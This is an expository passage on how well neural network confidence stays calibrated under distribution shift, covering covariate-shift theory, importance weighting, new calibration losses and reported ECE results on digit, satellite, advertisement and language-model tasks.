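Pretrained models can still be overconfident when inputs shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images on images with artificial cloud added. Under heavy cloud, one model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 40.0%, and 40.3% after temperature scaling fitted on clear images. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process, which accounts for uncertainty about the function it has learned, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud with little change in accuracy.

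### When calibration survives a shift

Some shifts change which inputs are common without changing the class probabilities for any given input. This is covariate shift. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove exactly when calibration survives it. For every reported probability s, the true probability has to have the same average over both groups of inputs:

average over familiar inputs given s = average over new inputs given s

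Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.80 to its predictions on both clear and grainy scans, but is correct on 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the grainy ones. If each kind makes up half of the familiar scans, the network is correct 80% of the time and is calibrated. If 80% of the scans from a new machine are grainy, it is correct only 71% of the time, even though its accuracy on each kind hasn't changed.

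If a network were right on 95% of clear scans and 65% of grainy ones, and reported confidences of 0.95 and 0.65, it would be calibrated on any mixture of the two. Calibration is therefore most robust to covariate shift when the network reports the true probability for each input, which a strictly proper loss rewards. A loss that makes confidences on easy and hard images more similar, as label smoothing can, makes calibration depend more on the mixture.

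If an engineer has unlabeled scans from the new machine, they can give each familiar scan a weight that reflects how common its kind is there. Here, weights of 0.4 for clear scans and 1.6 for grainy ones recover the correct figure of 71%. Afrin and Shihab note that this approach, called importance weighting, requires the familiar data to cover every kind of input in the new data. It also becomes unstable when some weights are very large.

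Dong and colleagues instead add a term to cross-entropy that penalizes any difference between the two averages in their condition. They estimate the true probabilities with a second output layer, and training requires unlabeled images from the new source. Their digit experiments combined two collections as familiar data and tested on a third. These are some of the ECEs, averaged over ten runs:

| New digits and network | No correction | Soft calibration loss | Temperature scaling | Importance weighting | New loss |
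|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten (MNIST), LeNet-5 | 27.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% | 26.9% | 8.5% |
| Postal (USPS), ResNet-20 | 9.1% | 9.3% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 61.9% | 62.2% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 21.5% |
| House numbers, DenseNet-40 | 80.8% | 81.2% | 77.2% | 72.9% | 38.4% |

Karandikar and colleagues' soft calibration loss didn't help here because it measured calibration only on familiar digits. The new loss did much better, but its ECE on house numbers remained above 20%. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 points across the digit experiments. If the DenseNet's original calibration error was all overconfidence, its accuracy was below 20%, so the network had learned little that it could apply to house numbers.

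The second output layer also learns from labels on familiar images, so its estimates can be wrong on new ones. The theory also assumes that the class probabilities for each input stay fixed. At least four of Roschewitz and colleagues' tasks also changed how common the classes were, which can change those probabilities. For example, the same ambiguous scan is more likely to show disease at a hospital where disease is more common.

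### Training without images from the new source

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, try to limit the trade-off without any data from the new source. They assume that shifts mostly alter fine detail, so they remove it from some training images. This pushes the network to rely on shapes, but strong filtering also makes it underconfident on familiar images.

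At each training step, the method calculates how the update would affect calibration on unfiltered training images. If the update would worsen calibration, the method removes the part responsible. It reportedly reduced a version of ECE with equally filled bins by 40% on tissue slides.

The guarantee is only that, for a small enough step, the update doesn't noticeably raise the calibration loss on the training images. Once the network has memorized those images, a low loss on them guarantees little about new ones.

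### Evidence beyond images

The findings of Roschewitz and colleagues about the combined loss, the texture images, and the order of correction and averaging all come from image classifiers. The results for foundation models under shift in *Beyond Overconfidence* and *Beyond Accuracy* also come from images, and Dong and colleagues add only simulated data points.

Ovadia and colleagues also trained a network on 37 million online advertisements to predict whether a user would click. They created shifted inputs by replacing some of each advertisement's categorical features with random values.

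| ECE on shifted advertisements | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 11.6% | 14.1% |

Temperature scaling made calibration worse. The ensemble had no advantage in ECE, but it had a better Brier score than the uncorrected network. The network saw each training example only once, so it may not have been overconfident on familiar data. If so, temperature scaling may have sharpened its predictions, as in the earlier example of an underconfident network.

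Ovadia and colleagues' newsgroup experiment is less relevant to calibration because its "shifted" posts came from topics outside the training classes. Temperature scaling did little to reduce the network's certainty about them.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) includes a small test of a new training method, EUA-Cal, on language models. The paper fine-tunes Llama3-8B on easy science questions, then tests it on harder science questions and two other question sets. It reports that calibration remained effective under these shifts. On distorted CIFAR images, EUA-Cal had a lower ECE than most alternatives at every strength of distortion.

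An effect found on images may be larger or smaller on text, even when its direction is the same. On the separate problem of matching the spread of human labels, *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) found that fitting the temperature to one-hot labels raised the Brier score by an average of 0.079 for text and 0.003 for images.
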